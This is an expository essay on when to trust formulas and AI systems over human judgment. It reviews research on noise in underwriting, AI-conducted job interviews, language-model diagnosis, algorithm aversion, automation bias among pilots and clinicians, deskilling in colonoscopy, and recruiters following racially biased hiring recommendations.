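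The explanation is that people do not stick to their own weights. The recruiter might count the test heavily for one applicant and barely at all for the next. If these departures reflected real insight they would make her more accurate, but research has generally found that they tell us little or nothing about how the applicant will perform. In that case, her accuracy is the product of three numbers:

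*r* = *R* × *G* × *K*

*R* is the accuracy of the best formula for the same facts. *G* is how closely the recruiter's usual weights match that formula's, and *K* is how consistently she applies them. The maximum for both *G* and *K* is 1. Suppose *R* is 0.44, *G* is 0.9 and *K* is 0.7. Her accuracy is 0.44 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.28. The model of her applies her usual weights with perfect consistency, so its accuracy is 0.44 × 0.9, or about 0.40. A recruiter whose weights are nearly ideal could fall as far behind the formula as the experts did in the studies of job performance, mostly because she applies them inconsistently.

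Because consistency matters so much, the weights in a formula only have to be roughly right. Kahneman and colleagues describe a rule that an employer could build without data on past hires, by choosing six to eight obviously relevant facts and giving them equal weight. In many contexts such rules are about as accurate as statistical models. Yet Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) note that people who select staff and students seldom combine information by formula, despite robust evidence in favour of doing so.

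Meehl recognised that people should sometimes overrule a formula. A formula might correctly give a professor a high chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. The applicant who left work to care for a dying parent is a similar exception. But people often think they see such exceptions where there are none. When experts in the studies departed from their usual way of weighing the evidence, the good departures were too rare, or too mixed up with bad ones, to improve their predictions. Managers who override hiring tests run the same risk.

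An employer can still take the dying parent into account. It can ask every applicant to explain employment gaps and adjust the formula accordingly, or it can allow an override only for facts that someone can check. Either would be more accurate than letting recruiters depart from the formula whenever they feel a case is special.

### Fifty-five per cent

Inconsistency within one expert's judgments makes them less accurate, and inconsistency between experts is also unfair, because the result depends on who handles the file. *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise'* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes a 2015 test of consistency between underwriters, the employees who set premiums, at a large insurance company. Forty-eight underwriters read realistic summaries of risks and priced them as they would in their jobs. The cases were routine but expensive, such as insuring a financial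 firm against fraud, according to an interview with Kahneman quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019).

Researchers compared the premiums that pairs of underwriters at an insurance company set for the same risk, dividing the difference between the two premiums by their average. Executives at the company expected a difference of about 10%. The median was 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review of the book *Noise*. Premiums of $9,500 and $16,700 would differ by that much. The median difference among claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, was 43%.

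Experience may not make people's judgments much more consistent. When Kahneman and colleagues ran similar audits at two financial firms, employees spent about half a day on two to four cases without knowing that the study was about reliability. Their judgments of the same case differed by an average of 48% at one firm and 60% at the other. Among employees with at least five years in the job, the averages were 46% and 62%.

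These audits measure disagreement and not error, since nobody knew the right premium. But if two customers with the same risk get such different prices, at least one price must be wrong. A formula would charge both the same, which removes this kind of error without removing bias. Statisticians combine the two in one measure:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the right premium is $10,000. Underwriters charge this on average, with a standard deviation of $3,000, while a program always charges $12,000. The underwriters' average squared error is 9 million and the program's is 4 million, so the program is more accurate by this measure even though it overcharges every customer. If it overcharged only disabled customers, it would be even more accurate, but it would also discriminate. A low total error is therefore not enough to justify handing the decision over, and somebody also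 has to check who bears the remaining errors.

An insurer could also reduce noise without software. Kahneman says in the interview that Google has at least four people assess each job candidate independently, which at least halves the spread of the errors. But that takes four times as much work. Software takes less work and is consistent, provided it always gives the same answer to the same question. A fixed formula does this, but a language model may not.

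### Seventy thousand job interviews

Software can also work at any hour and handle many cases at once. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested this in real hiring, with 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants who had passed an initial screening to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent said at the start that it was an AI. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and, like them, could adapt its follow-up questions.

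Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes the experiment as a study of "machine screening", but the AI only asked the interview questions. A human recruiter made every decision after reviewing the interview and the applicant's scores on a standardised test.

Of the applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by recruiters. That is 12% more, or about ten more offers per 1,000 applicants. The firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay in it for at least a month. In a later version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report that the people hired were no less productive.

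Jabarian and Henkel think the AI did better because it collected more of the information that recruiters need. This is plausible, but the difference was modest. They classified 42% of the AI's interviews as comprehensive, compared with 39% of the recruiters'. Recruiters also judged their own interviews in one group and the AI's in the other, so some of the effect may come from having someone other than the interviewer judge the answers. The extra hires were no more likely to leave, which suggests that recruiters did not simply lower their standards for interviews they had not conducted.

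The AI made the process slower. Among successful remote applicants, the median wait for an interview fell from 0.51 days to 0.32, but recruiters then took 6.69 days to decide about the AI's interviews, compared with 2.58 days for their own. The median time from application to first day at work rose from 19 days to 22. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview cost about $2.48 at local wages and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the supplier, so it was also uncertain whether the AI saved money.

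Someone who favours automation could say that the recruiters were the bottleneck and that the firm should let software decide as well. We cannot tell from this experiment what would happen then. Kuncel and colleagues concluded that people are good at collecting information and bad at combining it, but this firm had the machine collect the information and people combine it. The result suggests that machines can also be good at collecting information. Other employers have gone further, and *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes AI assessment of recorded interview answers as widely used.

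Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the study ended. The firm supplied the data but had no role in the analysis.

### Testing a rule on altered cases

If a rejected applicant suspects that a recruiter marked her down for being a woman, an investigator can ask the recruiter, but he may lie or may not know whether he did. The investigator also cannot show him the same application with a man's name on it and expect an honest second reading.

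Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that an investigator can test software for discrimination as often as necessary. They add that building software requires people to make choices that can leave a record, such as which outcome to predict and which past cases to learn from. An investigator can examine those choices instead of guessing at a recruiter's motives.

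Testing a program with altered cases does not reveal every bias. The hospital software that predicted costs instead of illness did not use race, so changing a patient's race would not have changed the score, and the software would have passed the test. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing scores with patients' later health. An auditor therefore needs to know what happened to people as well as have access to the program.

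Most outsiders can't inspect the software, which companies often treat as a trade secret, and a rejected applicant can't test it on a thousand versions of her CV. A secret program is at least as opaque to her as a recruiter, whom a lawyer could cross-examine. Kleinberg and colleagues accept this and make their claim conditional on laws requiring organisations to keep the relevant data and open it to inspection. For a language model, the employer would also have to keep the version it used, since testing this month's model reveals little about a rejection last year. Secrecy is still easier to remedy in software than in people, because a court can order a company to hand over its program but cannot make a recruiter disclose unconscious reasons.

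Scale is a more serious objection. A prejudiced recruiter harms the people whose applications she reads, while a fault in popular software affects everyone it scores. The bias in the hospital software affected patients far beyond the hospital where researchers found it. But the manufacturer could also test a single change that removed most of the bias, and nobody could correct thousands of doctors that way. The argument from auditability therefore depends on the audits people actually carry out, since a fault that nobody finds will keep affecting people on that scale.

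### AI alone against clinicians

The older research compared experts with simple formulas. Recent studies compare doctors with language models, which can work from a patient's story as well as a list of measurements.

Some of the most dramatic results come from written cases. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested software on 304 difficult cases from a medical journal. The software started with a short description, asked questions and ordered tests, then gave a diagnosis. At its most accurate setting, it was right 85.5% of the time, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20% on the cases they attempted. The doctors were at a disadvantage because they could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, and they were generalists facing cases that a hospital would send to specialists.

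Peter Brodeur and colleagues tested a large language model on the records of real emergency patients in part of *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (first released in 2024 and later extended). The model and two experienced doctors read the same notes, beginning with the little that staff knew when the patient arrived. At that stage, the model's diagnosis was correct or very close for about two thirds of patients, compared with roughly half for the doctors. The test used stored records, so nobody treated a patient on the model's advice.

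Dan Zeltzer and colleagues (2025) studied treatment decisions in 461 online urgent care visits by real patients with common complaints such as coughs and urinary infections. An AI system questioned each patient by text and made recommendations, and a doctor then saw the patient by video and decided what to do. Other doctors later rated 77% of the AI's recommendations as optimal, compared with 67% of the treating doctors' decisions. They judged 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the treating doctors' decisions potentially harmful. The company that makes the system funded the study, and the treating doctors could see the AI's recommendations, so the study did not compare the AI with doctors working entirely alone.

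These studies make it hard to argue that a doctor's unaided judgement is generally better. They tested older models than those now on sale, so their results probably understate what current models can do with the same material. The studies are weaker evidence for letting software treat patients by itself. In written cases and hospital notes, a person has already examined the patient and decided what to record. Zeltzer and colleagues' system collected its own information, but only about common complaints. None of the three studies compared how patients fared under software alone and under a doctor alone.

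### Do people reject machine decisions?

Even an accurate system may fail if people will not accept it. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called this reluctance "algorithm aversion" in a 2015 paper of the same name. In their experiments, people chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for example of how well business students would do. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. They seem to have compared the model with a perfect forecaster instead of with the human.

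In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 71% of Americans opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision, and only 7% were in favour. However, the survey is more than three years old, and it asked about a situation that few respondents would have knowingly experienced.

When Jabarian and Henkel offered real applicants a choice, 78% picked the AI interviewer. Applicants who were interviewed by the AI were as likely as others to accept a job offer, and fewer reported gender discrimination (3.3% versus 6.0%). About 5% ended the interview because they did not want to talk to a machine. But the firm had told applicants that a human would make the hiring decision. People may be happy to answer a machine's questions and still object to being rejected by it, so the experiment does not contradict the survey.

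Human involvement seems to affect applicants' feelings most when they are rejected. A review of research on hiring software, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), cites two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which applicants thought more highly of an organisation if a human manager reviewed the AI's rejection.

An employer should take applicants' discomfort with machine decisions seriously, but it is a dangerous reason for adding a human reviewer. If the manager who reviews the decisions almost never changes one, applicants feel better only because they have misunderstood what the manager does. Discomfort is also not always a good guide to people's interests. A patient who turns down a more accurate diagnosis because software once made a mistake may be worse off by their own standards, although they are entitled to turn it down. People may also dislike something about machine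 decisions that an organisation can fix, such as not getting a reason or having nobody to reply to.

### Approving and refusing

An organisation can also leave only part of the decision to the machine, letting software approve cases and having people decide those that might be refused. Health insurers already use AI more often to approve prior authorization requests than to deny them.

Suppose clinicians spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 treatment requests, or about 167 hours in total. If software can approve 700 immediately, those patients get an answer the same day, and the clinicians can spend 33 minutes on each of the other 300 in the same total time. Nobody loses treatment that a clinician would have approved. However, the insurer would pay for any unnecessary treatment that clinicians would have caught among the 700. Ten such cases at $10,000 each would cost it $100,000.

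When software wrongly approves a treatment, the insurer loses money. It has the records and the motive to discover that loss, and can raise the threshold for approval if the loss becomes too large. When software wrongly refuses a treatment, the patient bears the consequences. Most patients do not appeal, so the insurer may never learn of the mistake, and it saves money by refusing. Automated refusals also cost almost nothing to issue, which removes one of the few financial reasons to refuse less often. Equal accuracy is therefore not a good enough reason to automate both approvals and refusals.

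Approvals can do harm. An unnecessary operation can injure a patient, so software should not approve one merely because the insurer is willing to pay. When the number of places is fixed, accepting one person means rejecting another, so an employer with 100 places and 10,000 applicants cannot automate its acceptances without automating most of its rejections. The firm in the interview experiment, however, judged whether each applicant was good enough, which makes acceptance there more like approving a claim.

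In medicine, a mistaken all-clear can have the same effect as a refusal. A woman whose mammogram misses her cancer gets no further tests.

Some refusals are still reasonable to automate. If a form lacks a membership number, the system can refuse it instantly and identify the missing number, so the doctor can correct the form within minutes. Human review would only add delay. The doctor's office can check the reason, and the mistake does little damage if somebody fixes it quickly.

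Refusals that depend on a prediction are harder to leave to software. Suppose software correctly gives each of 1,000 patients a 1% chance of needing the treatment their doctor requested. Refusing them all would be right in 990 cases and would deny ten people care they needed. The scores don't identify those ten, because every patient has the same one. A clinician who reads the files might find them, but would have to disagree with a recommendation that is right 99 times out of 100.

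## How often do clinicians accept a wrong recommendation?

The first psychological studies of how people respond to a machine that is usually right involved pilots. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, *Philosophy & Technology*, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which Kathleen Mosier and colleagues simulated an engine fire. An automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of the pilots using it did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the recommendation. Only 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

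Researchers call following a system's wrong advice an error of commission. For example, a radiologist might order more tests because software marked a healthy blood vessel. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, as when a radiologist overlooks a visible tumour that the software didn't mark. Either error counts as automation bias only if the person could have found evidence that the system was wrong, so missing a cancer that doesn't show on the scan doesn't count.

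### Eighty students and a flight simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students each completed eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students had heard beforehand that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were.

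Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or about 65%, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

Even so, the aid improved their overall performance. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. A hospital that looked only at total accuracy would see an improvement and could easily overlook the new errors.

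### Why people follow wrong advice

Skitka and colleagues think the main cause is saved effort. Checking a gauge takes attention, so people with an aid start to wait for its announcements instead of looking. Overestimating the aid does not explain the students' behaviour very well, because on average they thought it was about 82% reliable when it was 94% reliable.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), whom Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, put more weight on trust. They treat automation bias as the result of trusting a system too much. A doctor who has seen 500 correct recommendations has good reason to trust the next one, but much less reason if the patient's file contradicts it.

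People can also trust a machine because of its reputation. In a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, people decided whether to cooperate with a stranger in a game. Among those who had judged the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. Doctors may distinguish less between the two sources. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or an expert.

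The students in the simulator were doing several things at once, but automation bias doesn't require divided attention. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found it in people with a single task, such as interpreting an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Researchers traditionally attributed the bias to divided attention, which may still make it worse.

A fourth possible cause is diffused responsibility, in which people feel that the job belongs partly to the machine. In Skitka's experiment, students who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of omission (correlation 0.44) and commission (0.66). They answered the questionnaire afterwards, though, so some may have been explaining mistakes they already knew about. In a second experiment, pairs of students who shared responsibility for monitoring made about as many errors as students working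 alone.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" makes different problems sound like one failing, so organisations turn to training or new procedures that address only some of the causes. A doctor who has no time to open the file needs a different remedy from one who opens it and still trusts the software.

### Not looking, and looking but following anyway

Jovchevski and colleagues use the term weak automation bias for cases where a person follows a system without checking easily available evidence against it. They call it strong automation bias when the person knows about the evidence and follows the system anyway.

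Suppose an insurer's software recommends refusing a back operation because it found no physiotherapy in the patient's record, but a letter in the file shows she had six weeks of it. A claims doctor who signs the refusal without opening the letter shows weak automation bias. The bias is strong if the doctor reads the letter, concludes that the patient qualifies, and signs anyway because the software is usually right.

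Jovchevski and colleagues think the first doctor is negligent, because she did not take the care her role requires. This holds only if she had a realistic chance to check. They do not count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as negligence, even where the contrary evidence was technically available.

On this account, the second doctor's fault is deference. She did look, so she was not negligent, but she treated the software's judgement as more authoritative than her own simply because it came from the software. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that such deference interferes with her autonomy and with her duty to exercise human judgement when the stakes are high.

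The paper argues that if someone follows software and the decision turns out to be wrong, it was biased if they had a specific reason to distrust the software in that case, however unsure they felt. This is a reply to the objection that a doctor who is unsure of herself may be right to defer to a system with a good record. In the paper's example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. The software rates her as high risk. He knows its training data included too few people with incomes like hers, but he follows it because it has usually been right.

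This is convincing for the loan officer, but many reviewers know of no such weakness. The authors also judge whether trust was excessive partly by whether the decisions were correct, and one bad outcome is poor evidence of excessive trust. Someone who always follows a system that is right 99 times out of 100 will sometimes be wrong, but may still do better than by relying on their own opinion. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people at something they cannot verify. Distinguishing strong automation bias from sensible deference therefore requires the system's record on similar cases as well as the case that went wrong.

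Some people follow a system they do not trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools were reliable but preferred to use them because doing so reduced their own professional risk. This is not automation bias, and more evidence of the tools' mistakes might not change their behavior.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

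Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) systematically reviewed medical research on the frequency of automation bias, the factors that affect it and ways to reduce it. In many later experiments, researchers deliberately introduced errors. In one by Lyell and colleagues (2017), 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulation. In the simpler cases, wrong advice from the software increased errors of commission by 65.8% and errors of omission by 33.3%, compared with prescribing without the software. This was partly because students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistakes.

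The best-known experiment with qualified doctors is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. They believed a new AI system was suggesting a grade for each one, but the system was simulated. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish trust, and made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

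*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used real mistakes made by commercial software. Nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. They read every scan twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the software had marked something that was not an aneurysm.

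| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms graded correctly after a right suggestion | Mammograms graded correctly after a wrong suggestion | False alarms on brain scans: rated "certainly not" an aneurysm without software | The same places, with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

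The radiologists in the mammogram study never read scans without a suggestion, so the gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions combines the help from right ones with the harm from wrong ones. If the least experienced group would have graded 60% correctly by themselves, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 percentage points, not the full 60-point gap.

Kim and colleagues compared each radiologist's performance with and without the software, which isolates the harm much better. The most experienced readers did not change overall, and the change in the middle group was small enough to be chance. The least experienced recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for the false alarms with the software and 9 without it, though each level had only three readers. The least experienced readers also found every real aneurysm with the software but only 69% without it, so taking it away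 would have hurt patients.

Two of the nine radiologists said the legal risk would make them feel obliged to follow up anything the software marked, even if they doubted it. In practice, some false alarms may therefore lead to tests because radiologists fear liability rather than because they trust the software too much.

Experience usually gives some protection against wrong recommendations. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) reports that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice. But Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones, so a hospital should not assume that seniority will protect against both kinds of error.

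There is less evidence on omissions. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten readers from the British breast screening service. On cancers that the software failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. The sample was small, and the researchers included an unusually high number of software errors in the test. Still, a fall that large suggests that readers can take the absence of a mark to mean there is no cancer.

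### Doctors advised by a language model

A language model can produce reasons with its answer, which might help a doctor spot a mistake or make the mistake more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients, and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically.

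Three other physicians scored the participants' reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. Participants given sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The participants' first choice of diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time with sound recommendations and 76.1% of the time with the planted errors.

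These averages understate the harm of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the second group were sound. If the sound recommendations helped this group as much as they helped the first, the loss on the other three cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may also have avoided the errors by not consulting it.

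Some doctors in the trial still accepted wrong recommendations after a 20-hour course. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but that matters little here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. Better models make fewer mistakes, but doctors may find the remaining ones just as hard to notice.

A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested 72 trained physicians with the newer ChatGPT-5.1. Both groups received recommendations with errors planted in three of six cases, and the group that also saw warning cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher. Neither group received only sound advice, so the trial couldn't measure how much the errors lowered scores.

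*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study in which participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they trusted them less on average than the right ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice of any kind, and even less when it was wrong. The dermatologists were specialists looking at images in their own field, which may explain much of the difference.

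### What counts as accepting a wrong recommendation?

The simplest measure is how often a person's answer matches the system's wrong one. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors reading breast images, measured automation bias this way. But some of those doctors might have made the same mistake without any advice.

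In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation. For each case, random assignment determined which doctors could see its suggestions. When the assistant was wrong and the doctor could see its suggestion, the doctor's first diagnosis matched the mistake 56% of the time. When the doctor could not see the suggestion, the diagnosis still matched 39% of the time.

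The visible suggestion therefore accounts for about 17 of the 56 percentage points, and the study was too small to rule out chance as the cause of those 17. The assistant also raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the correct one, from 62% to 75%. The doctors without it could not look anything up, so the benefit may be smaller in a doctor's surgery. One of the study's authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

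A more direct method is to record a person's judgement with and without the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study by Rosbach and colleagues, did this with 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the experts abandoned their own assessment for a conflicting AI recommendation in 67 of 560 estimates. They improved their answer 29 times and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one 38 times. *Stuck on Suggestions* gives the rate of automation bias as about 7% (38 of 560). Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

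The 7% for pathologists and the roughly 65% for Skitka's students measure different things, so they don't show that pathologists resist wrong advice ten times better. The students' figure is the share of wrong instructions they followed, while the pathologists' is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right. The pathologists' figure also excludes anyone who would have been wrong without the AI's advice.

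Reviewers can reject correct recommendations as well as accept wrong ones, so even a well-measured rate of accepted errors shows only half of their performance. Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 950 are right, and two doctors review them all.

| Who decides | Wrong recommendations accepted (of 50) | Right recommendations rejected (of 950) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
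| Software alone | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Trusting doctor | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Sceptical doctor | 15 | 60 | 75 |

The trusting doctor accepts 80% of the wrong recommendations and the sceptical doctor only 30%. A study that reported only these rates would rank the sceptical doctor far higher, although she makes the most errors. She rejects only about 6% of the right recommendations, but there are 19 times as many right recommendations as wrong ones. Her errors might still be preferable if they did less harm, for example if she wrongly approved treatments and the trusting doctor wrongly refused them.

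*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) is one of the studies that report both rates. With a version of GPT-o3 that could use tools, physicians trusted a wrong answer in 49 cases (23.9%) and distrusted a right one in 5 cases (4.6%). Adding these percentages would be misleading, because the case counts imply that they are based on different totals, about 205 and 109.

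### From the laboratory to the clinic

The harm from wrong advice in a hospital depends on how often the software is wrong and how often people accept its mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues planted errors in 30% of their test cases. At that error rate, radiologists who accepted 60% of the errors would accept 180 per 1,000 scans. If the software were wrong 1% of the time, they would accept six.

Errors may be harder to catch when they are rare. A radiologist who has not seen a wrong suggestion for a month has less reason to be careful than a participant in an experiment who sees one every few minutes. Clinicians could therefore accept a higher proportion of wrong suggestions than participants do, even if they accept far fewer in total.

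Test cases also contain more disease than real ones. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half of the mammograms came from women with cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in the German screening programme. Participants know that their mistakes won't harm anyone, so they may be less careful than they would be with patients, but they may also have more time. Planted errors can be more or less obvious than software's real errors, many of which probably occur on difficult scans that a doctor might misread too.

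For these reasons, the laboratory results show that doctors at every level can follow wrong advice, but they are poor estimates of how often doctors do so. Studies of real patients are scarcer. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of ECG machines that print a diagnosis. When the machine wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. That acceptance rate is well below those in some of the experiments.

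The German screening study provides another rough estimate. Of the 1,077 alerts that radiologists accepted, 873 were false. The software gave at most 2,029 false alerts, so radiologists accepted at least 43% of them. Many of these decisions were probably still sensible, because about one in five of the women whose alerts they accepted had cancer, and at those odds a second look is worthwhile.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients. A statistical classifier did little better than chance at telling from doctors' notes whether the doctors had used the chatbot's assessment, which suggests that they had not simply adopted its output. But the comparison covered all the notes together, so it cannot show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

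### Loss of skill

A doctor who relies on software for long enough may become worse at judging cases without it, and she needs that skill to catch the software's mistakes.

The main evidence is Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark possible ones on the screen. Sánchez describes how the researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before four Polish centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

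The researchers did not assign patients at random, so a change in the doctors' skills may not explain the difference. The patients could have differed between the two periods, particularly if the centres used AI for those they thought most likely to have adenomas. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences, but they could not adjust for everything. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss would last.

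Even a real loss would have to be weighed against the software's benefits. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez also reviews, the software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, a gain of 14.4 points. If both effects were real and applied to the same clinic, patients as a whole would benefit if doctors used the software in more than about 30% of examinations. Patients examined without it, for instance when the system was out of order, would be worse off than before. Many of the extra adenomas in the trial were small, and neither study measured how many people later developed cancer.

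The subject has since attracted wider attention, including an article in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in June 2026, *The Deskilling Effect*. But when Sánchez searched the literature in July and August 2026, the Polish study was the only direct evidence he found that doctors' unaided performance declines after they use AI. The concern is plausible, but one observational study is not enough to show how common or serious the problem is.

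Trainees may be at greater risk than the experienced doctors in Poland. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish losing a skill through disuse from never having the chance to develop it. In the aneurysm study, the inexperienced radiologists depended most on the software and were the most easily misled by it. If they read every scan with its help, they may never develop the judgement that helped their senior colleagues reject its false alarms. The Polish study cannot show whether this happens, because all of its doctors had learned to find adenomas before the software was introduced.

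## Do recruiters correct a biased or mistaken hiring tool?

Recruiters rarely find out that they have rejected a good applicant, whereas a doctor who accepts a wrong recommendation may find out when the patient comes back. A hiring tool is mistaken if it recommends people who do the job worse than those it passed over, and biased if it recommends one group of applicants over another that is equally good. A recruiter may spot a mistake by reading one application carefully, but may notice bias only by comparing the tool's recommendations across many applications.

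### Recommendations biased by race

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to choose applicants for jobs such as construction manager, nurse practitioner and housekeeper. In each of four rounds, participants had four minutes to read five men's CVs and pick three of the men to interview. The applicants' names and memberships of associations indicated their race. Four applicants were about equally qualified. Two were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant picked him.

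Participants chose applicants without help in the first round. In the other three, they saw recommendations that the researchers wrote to imitate an AI system. One set was neutral and recommended one White applicant and one who was not White. Another was mildly biased and favoured White applicants about three quarters of the time, as real language models had when the researchers used them to rank the CVs. The third was severely biased and recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. Some participants saw the same biases in reverse.

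| Recommendations | Participants who picked two White applicants and one other, well-paid jobs | The same, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Mild bias towards White applicants | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Severe bias towards White applicants | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Mild bias against White applicants | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias against White applicants | 9.3% | 13.8% |

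For well-paid jobs, severe bias raised a qualified White applicant's chance of an interview from about 75% to 95% and lowered an equally qualified non-White applicant's from about 75% to 55%. The 90% figure does not mean that 90% of the people chosen were White, because anyone who picked three of the four qualified applicants had to include both groups.

When the tool was mildly biased, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from its recommendations, so human review removed no measurable part of the bias. When the tool was severely biased, participants followed it slightly less closely.

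The participants had no good reason to reject any single recommendation, because the applicants were equally qualified and following it did not give the employer a worse hire. They could have noticed that both recommended applicants were of the same race, but each participant saw the severe bias in only one round. A recruiter who uses the same tool for months has a better chance of noticing a pattern, but also has more time to get used to it. The participants were recruited online and were not professional recruiters, although those with more hiring experience did not choose significantly differently.

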